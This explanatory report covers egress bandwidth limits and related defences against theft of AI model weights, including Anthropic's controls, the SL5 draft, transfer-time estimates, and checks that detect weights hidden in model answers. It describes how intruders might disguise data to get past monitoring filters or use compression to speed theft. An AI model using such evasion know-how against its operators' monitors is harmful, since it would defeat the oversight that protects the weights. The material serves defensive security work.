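Another proposal would make partial copies less useful. An operator can rearrange a model's internal units without affecting its answers, as long as all their connections change to match. If the operator did this regularly, pieces that an intruder copied on different days would not fit together. The intruder would have to undo each rearrangement, which might be hard to do unnoticed, or send out much more data.

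### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced a limit on outgoing data, or egress, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The limit was one of more than 100 new security controls under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for models that might help people make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the egress controls "preliminary". Most of the other measures it describes follow established practice at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic considered the egress controls more unusual and experimental.

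The controls restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments where the weights are stored. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. In 2025, Anthropic expected that copying the weights out undetected would eventually become very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise largely compromised its systems, but it did not claim that the limit was yet low enough to stop a theft. It reported that setting a limit had already been useful because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Its report does not give the maximum rate allowed.

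In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed the egress controls first among ten notable measures. It said only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. The egress limit was still on the list in August, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of that year's second report. Anthropic had removed its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying the six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limit has known gaps.

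None of these protections is meant to stop the most capable attackers. All three reports exclude states that target Anthropic with newly discovered software flaws, and insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. According to rud.is, the August report says that no frontier developer can currently defend against such attackers. The report also predicts that the incentive to steal weights will grow, partly because Anthropic is making it harder to copy a model's abilities in other ways.

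Anthropic described the limit in 2025 as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small-scale trial of isolated networks with a few restricted remote connections, to find out how much they would slow down its staff. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Anthropic (2026) reported in its safety roadmap that by October it had built a prototype and planned to run inference in isolated environments in the near future. A model that serves outside customers from such an environment still needs a connection to send them answers, and an egress limit could restrict that connection.

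### The limit in the SL5 standard

A draft industry standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, requires a limit on outgoing data. Its goal is Security Level 5 (SL5), the term used in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* for protection that could plausibly withstand the most capable states. In the draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attack on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their organisation, the SL5 Task Force, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but state that this does not imply endorsement.

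The standard keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave each enclave, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long for the thief even if nobody detected the theft. Monitoring and other defences add protection, but the limit must still hold if they fail.

Thiergart and colleagues say this requirement assumes that the weights are substantially larger than the output that has to leave. If they are not, the company needs other controls. The draft sets no figure for the limit and lists the right level as an open question that depends on the size of the model and the expected attacker.

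The assumption is more likely to hold in the situation the standard mainly addresses, an AI company close to automating its own research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so less text would have to go to customers. The draft also suggests reducing the output by keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, and by removing the model's reasoning or combining results before sending them. The strongest model might send out only a plan for an experiment, for weaker models outside to carry out.

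A strict egress limit also restricts the company's own training. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves may not be directly networked to each other. Transfers too large for the limit, including full gradients, must travel on encrypted storage devices, so ordinary training across several enclaves would be impractical. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning might still work if couriers carried the updates between sites once a day. They ask for other ideas and acknowledge that training across distant sites may prove infeasible.

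### Physical removal of the weights

A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage device. Weights that would take a long time to send through a restricted cable can fit on hardware small enough to hide. Greenblatt still regards the limit as progress, because an attacker who could otherwise work from another country would need someone on site.

Greenblatt's outline of a secure data centre has thick walls and a single entrance for people, power and cables. Once the weights are inside, nothing physical may leave except staff, whom guards search and scan. Metal detectors could miss a storage device that contains no metal, but the attacker would have to use a less common device than a thumb drive. Staff work in groups of five and watch each other. If hardware rarely needs attention, few people have to enter, which would keep the cost down. Several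 independent devices measure the outgoing data. If they all fail, the cable is still too slow to carry the weights out quickly.

The SL5 draft has similar rules. It requires entry chambers that stop one person from following another in, and shielded racks for the systems that process the weights. People who enter without an escort must pass the strictest level of staff vetting and work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Their rule for large transfers makes physical protection more necessary, because it means authorised people will sometimes carry weights between buildings.

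Anthropic has done less on physical security so far. It says its work on isolated networks focused on lost productivity rather than on corresponding physical security. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to its goals because it is building more of its own.

### Misuse in place and copying through answers

An intruder who controls the servers can use the model there without copying the weights out. The requests and answers are small, so they would fit under any limit that lets customers use the service. Greenblatt thinks this is probably much less harmful than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems. Once the company discovers the break-in, it can end this misuse, which it could not do with a stolen copy. Greenblatt hopes monitoring would make long-term misuse hard to hide, but offers no strong solution.

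An egress limit also gives little protection against distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's August 2026 report set the threshold for a successful distillation attack at roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in abilities the company considers high-risk, according to rud.is. That many transcripts would normally take up far less space than the weights. Anthropic defends against distillation by changing what the answers contain, for example by replacing the model's reasoning with a summary.

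### Small models with many users

The protection is weakest for small, heavily used models. Developers often train such models on far more than 20 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. Greenblatt gives GPT-3.5 Turbo as a probable example. The text these models generate can be many times larger than their weights. It is unclear how much the theft of such models would matter.

The problem is even greater for a company that runs a public model with private LoRA additions, because only the additions are secret. Rinberg and colleagues consider 100 MB of additions at an organisation that sends out 1 GB of ordinary traffic a day. A limit of 1 GB a day would delay a thief by only 2.4 hours. Even if exact compression allowed a limit ten times lower, a thief could take the additions within a day.

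## How long copying out a model's weights would take

The time a thief needs to copy a model's weights depends on the file's size and the egress limit. Companies that publish their weights reveal the size, but most developers of closed models keep it secret, so outsiders have to guess.

### From the number of weights to the size of the file

Moonshot AI's open models nearly tripled in size between 2025 and 2026. Kimi K2 (2025) has 1.04 trillion weights, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and in July the company called it the largest open-weight system in the world, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of an improved version in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Its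 download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, also lists 2.8 trillion. The French company Mistral published a model with 1 trillion weights in October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

The size of the file also depends on how precisely the developer stores each weight:

file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 TB. At 4 bits it takes up about 1.4 TB, which the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives as the minimum storage for running it. Moonshot AI trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights in the later stages of training, according to its model description, *Kimi K3*. K3 has about seven times as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B, but at 4 bits its file is less than twice as large as Llama's 810 GB at 16 bits.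 The time needed to copy recent models has therefore grown less than their number of weights.

Estimates for closed models are much less certain. Lucid Computing's figure of 6 trillion weights for Anthropic's Fable is a guess. The post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* examines a paper that estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion weights and Claude Opus 4.6 has 5.3 trillion. The paper's lead author, Bojie Li, measured how much factual knowledge open models of known size contain, then used the relationship between knowledge and size to estimate the size of closed models. According to longform.social, 68.5 per cent of the predictions in tests on open models were within a factor of two of the true size, and 87.6 per cent were within a factor of three. But the largest open model has only 2.8 trillion weights, so nobody can check the method at the sizes it estimated for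 these two closed models. Critics who re-examined the results thought the relationship generally held, but that the paper overstated its strength.

According to a commenter on the post by Rinberg and colleagues, Elon Musk gave the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4 as 3 trillion weights, and Grok 5 as 6 trillion. The commenter puts the 3-trillion-weight models at 1.5 TB if stored at 4 bits per weight, or 3 TB at 8 bits.

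| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 0.81 TB | 0.41 TB | 0.20 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | 1 trillion | 2.0 TB | 1.0 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 2.1 TB | 1.0 TB | 0.5 TB |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (outside guess) | 5.3 trillion | 10.6 TB | 5.3 TB | 2.7 TB |
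| Claude Fable (outside guess) | 6 trillion | 12 TB | 6 TB | 3 TB |
| GPT-5.5 (outside guess) | 9.7 trillion | 19.4 TB | 9.7 TB | 4.9 TB |

Outsiders don't know how many weights a closed model has or the precision at which they are stored. Even if the guess for GPT-5.5's number of weights is correct, its file could be from about 5 to 19 TB, depending on the precision. Anthropic's phrase "multi-terabyte model weights" is consistent with every figure for its two models.

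Frontier models have also shrunk in the past. Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller* estimated that the original GPT-4o had around 200 billion weights and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, roughly a tenth as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI did not expect the decline to continue, and the later estimates suggest it was right. But a defence that relies on the size of the weights gets weaker whenever a developer makes its models smaller to save money.

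### Published transfer times

Most published transfer times assume a model of about 1 TB, which is smaller than most of the guesses above imply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect weights hidden in a model's answers, includes one calculation of transfer time.

| What moves | Size | Rate | Time | Source |
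|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private LoRA additions to a public model | 10–200 MB | 0.7 GB a day | 20 minutes to 8 hours | Rinberg and colleagues |
| A model | 1 TB | 1 TB a day | 1 day | Rinberg and colleagues |
| A model | 1,000 GB | 800 GB a day | 1.25 days | Example in an online forum |
| One pod's share of a forbidden training run | 14–30 TB | 1 Gb/s | 30–70 hours | Lucid Computing |
| A model, with a lower limit because answers are compressed | 1 TB | 50–200 GB a day | 5–20 days | Rinberg and colleagues |
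| Llama 3.1 405B | 812 GB | 1 Mb/s | 75 days | Scher and Thiergart |
| A model hidden in answers that the company checks | 1 TB | Less than 5 GB a day | More than 200 days | Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues |

Two of these times are for transfers other than theft. Scher and Thiergart calculated the 75 days for loading a model into a pod, and Lucid's 30 to 70 hours are for moving weights and training records between pods. The calculation would be the same for outgoing data because both proposals set the same cap in each direction.

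A 1 Mb/s link carries 10.8 GB a day, and a 1 Gb/s link carries 10.8 TB. A limit of 1 TB a day, which Rinberg and colleagues consider roughly enough for all of OpenAI's text, equals 93 Mb/s. Lucid would let a single rack send more than ten times that.

The forum example started from Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day, or roughly 200 GB. A reader asked why the limit was then 800 GB. The reader argued that the traffic presumably came from several data centres and each could have its own, lower limit, so the theft might take ten days instead of about one. The author replied that most of the difference was an allowance for growth. If Google's output in July 2025 came from ten data centres, each would have sent out about 700 GB a day, though the author did not know how many Google has.

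The reader's point still holds, because each site's limit has to cover only that site's customers. Dividing the same traffic among more sites allows a lower limit at each, so an intruder who controls only one site would need proportionally longer to copy out the weights. Growth in traffic shortens that time unless the models grow as well.

### When a delay is long enough

A delay protects the weights if the defender can react before the copy is complete:

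time to copy the weights > time to notice the theft + time to stop it

The calculations in the table do not include the time needed to detect a theft, so they are not enough to judge whether a limit is adequate. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives a security team a chance to notice and respond. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be valuable.

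The main purpose of an egress limit is to make fast thefts impossible. Monitoring alone cannot do this, as Rinberg and colleagues explain, because a thief who can take everything at once doesn't need to avoid detection. If the copying takes days, the thief has to choose between sending a lot of data, which is easier to detect, and sending little, which takes longer. Monitoring can then turn a theft of intermediate length into a slow one.

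If copying out the weights takes one day, the company has only that day to notice the intrusion, work out what is happening and cut a connection that its customers depend on. If it takes 75 days, there is time for an investigation, but even that may not be enough if nobody notices anything. The SL5 draft therefore requires a bandwidth limit that would make the theft take unacceptably long even if it went undetected.

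A model's weights can remain a valuable starting point long after the company has replaced it, so it is harder to say when a model is out of date. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, 14 weeks after K3. At that pace, a theft that took 200 days could end two versions behind. But according to 问舟, Moonshot made the new version largely by giving K3 more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI reportedly based its improved models on GPT-4o for 18 months.

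Competition from open models may reduce the value of stolen weights faster than the developer's own releases do, because a thief gains less from a closed model if a free one is nearly as good. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent. The two models are not equivalent in every respect, since K3.1 Pro came only thirteenth among all models in Agent Arena, a ranking based on how agents perform for real users.

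This reasoning is about commercial value. Anthropic introduced its egress limit for models that might help people make weapons capable of mass casualties, and a stolen model would keep that ability even after better models appeared. Delaying the theft of such a model by a year or two is much less reassuring, and the company's ability to detect and stop the theft matters more.

### Why blocking training and preventing theft need different limits

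In Scher and Thiergart's ten-hour example, the same link may deter distributed training but offers no protection against theft. For Llama 3.1 405B, a transfer takes ten hours at about 180 Mb/s:

812 GB ÷ 36,000 s = 22.6 MB/s

Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which is about 930,000 steps at the batch size it used for most of the run. If the chips had to wait ten hours for an exchange after every step, training would take more than 1,000 years, but a thief would only have to send the weights once, which would take ten hours.

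The ten-hour link, at 22.6 MB/s, would hinder only training that exchanges full gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart want to block a run that needs less bandwidth, 13.1 MB/s per pod, which this link would not slow. Their proposed cap of 1 Mb/s is 180 times stricter than the ten-hour link.

Lucid's case shows the same difference between repeated and single transfers. If pods were reshuffled among routers every week, moving the data for a forbidden run would take 30 to 70 hours each time, or between a fifth and two-fifths of the week. A thief would have to move Lucid's finished 6 TB model only once, which would take about 13 hours through the same cap.

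Protection against theft requires a limit on the total data leaving the site, even if each pod has a stricter cap. At 1 Mb/s, one pod would need 75 days to send out Llama 3.1 405B, but a large data centre may run the same model in many pods. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give an example of a fast theft in which an intruder controls 10,000 servers and takes a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each.

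Exceptions to a bandwidth cap can allow weight theft while still hindering distributed training. At its fast setting, Scher and Thiergart's switch passes 812 GB in about 16 seconds. A brief fast period every 48 hours is therefore long enough to copy out the weights once, but does little for a training run that needs constant exchanges. To protect against both, an operator would have to restrict the fast setting to incoming data, or load models from encrypted storage devices as the SL5 draft proposes.

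### Compression of the weights

The times in the table assume that the thief has to send the complete file. A January 2026 study found that compressing the weights could cut the time needed to steal a model from months to days. Scher and Thiergart had already warned that easily compressed weights or gradients could cause problems for both kinds of limit, though they were less concerned about part of this problem when the aim is to block training. A company that bases its limit on the size of the stored file may therefore have much less time than it expects, so it needs a wide margin.

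### Lower limits, monitoring and checks

The most direct defence is to lower the bandwidth limit. Compressing the answers sent to customers and dividing traffic among sites both allow a lower limit. Any theft of weights through the network then takes longer, even if nobody notices it.

Monitoring works best against thieves in a hurry. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues describe simple filters that flag answers with suspicious patterns, and others that use a language model to flag improbable text. Both kinds take few resources to run and catch crude attempts, but a skilled intruder can disguise the data well enough to get past them.

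In a stricter proposed test, a separate, protected server repeats the calculation with the same weights, prompt and random numbers (which decide between likely tokens) and compares the results. This resembles the recomputation of outputs suggested for AI agreements. Since small differences between chips sometimes change a token, the server also estimates how likely each token was in an honest run. Someone who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and can do so undetected only where the server would accept more than one token.

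This limits hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights. If the company sends out 1 TB a day, less than 5 GB of that could be hidden data, so a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days to steal. The paper gives different false-alarm rates for the test, below 1 per cent in its summary and 0.01 per cent in its list of results.

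Checking an answer also takes less computing than writing it, because the server can read the finished text all at once. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues say this is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating the text token by token. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees without repeating the calculation, but for models of the Llama 2 generation they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. The check also reveals software faults that make a model give wrong answers.

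The test has not yet been shown to work on frontier models, as the largest model in the experiments has about a ninetieth as many weights as Kimi K3. The method also assumes that the checking server is secure, and it cannot detect a theft in which the model reveals its weights as part of its normal behaviour. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues aim mainly to move companies from Security Level 3 to Level 4 on RAND's scale. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, while Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable institutions. The researchers see their work as only a basis for Level 5.

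A data centre can change its stored weights regularly so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. This helps only if copying takes longer than the interval between changes. A weekly change would do nothing against a one-day theft but would interrupt a 75-day theft about ten times. The defence therefore depends on the egress limit, and a stricter limit makes it more effective.

The January 2026 study also examined ways to make weights harder to compress or harder for an intruder to find, as well as hidden marks that identify a stolen copy. It found the marks effective and cheap. They could help the owner prove where a copy came from, but they do not delay a theft.
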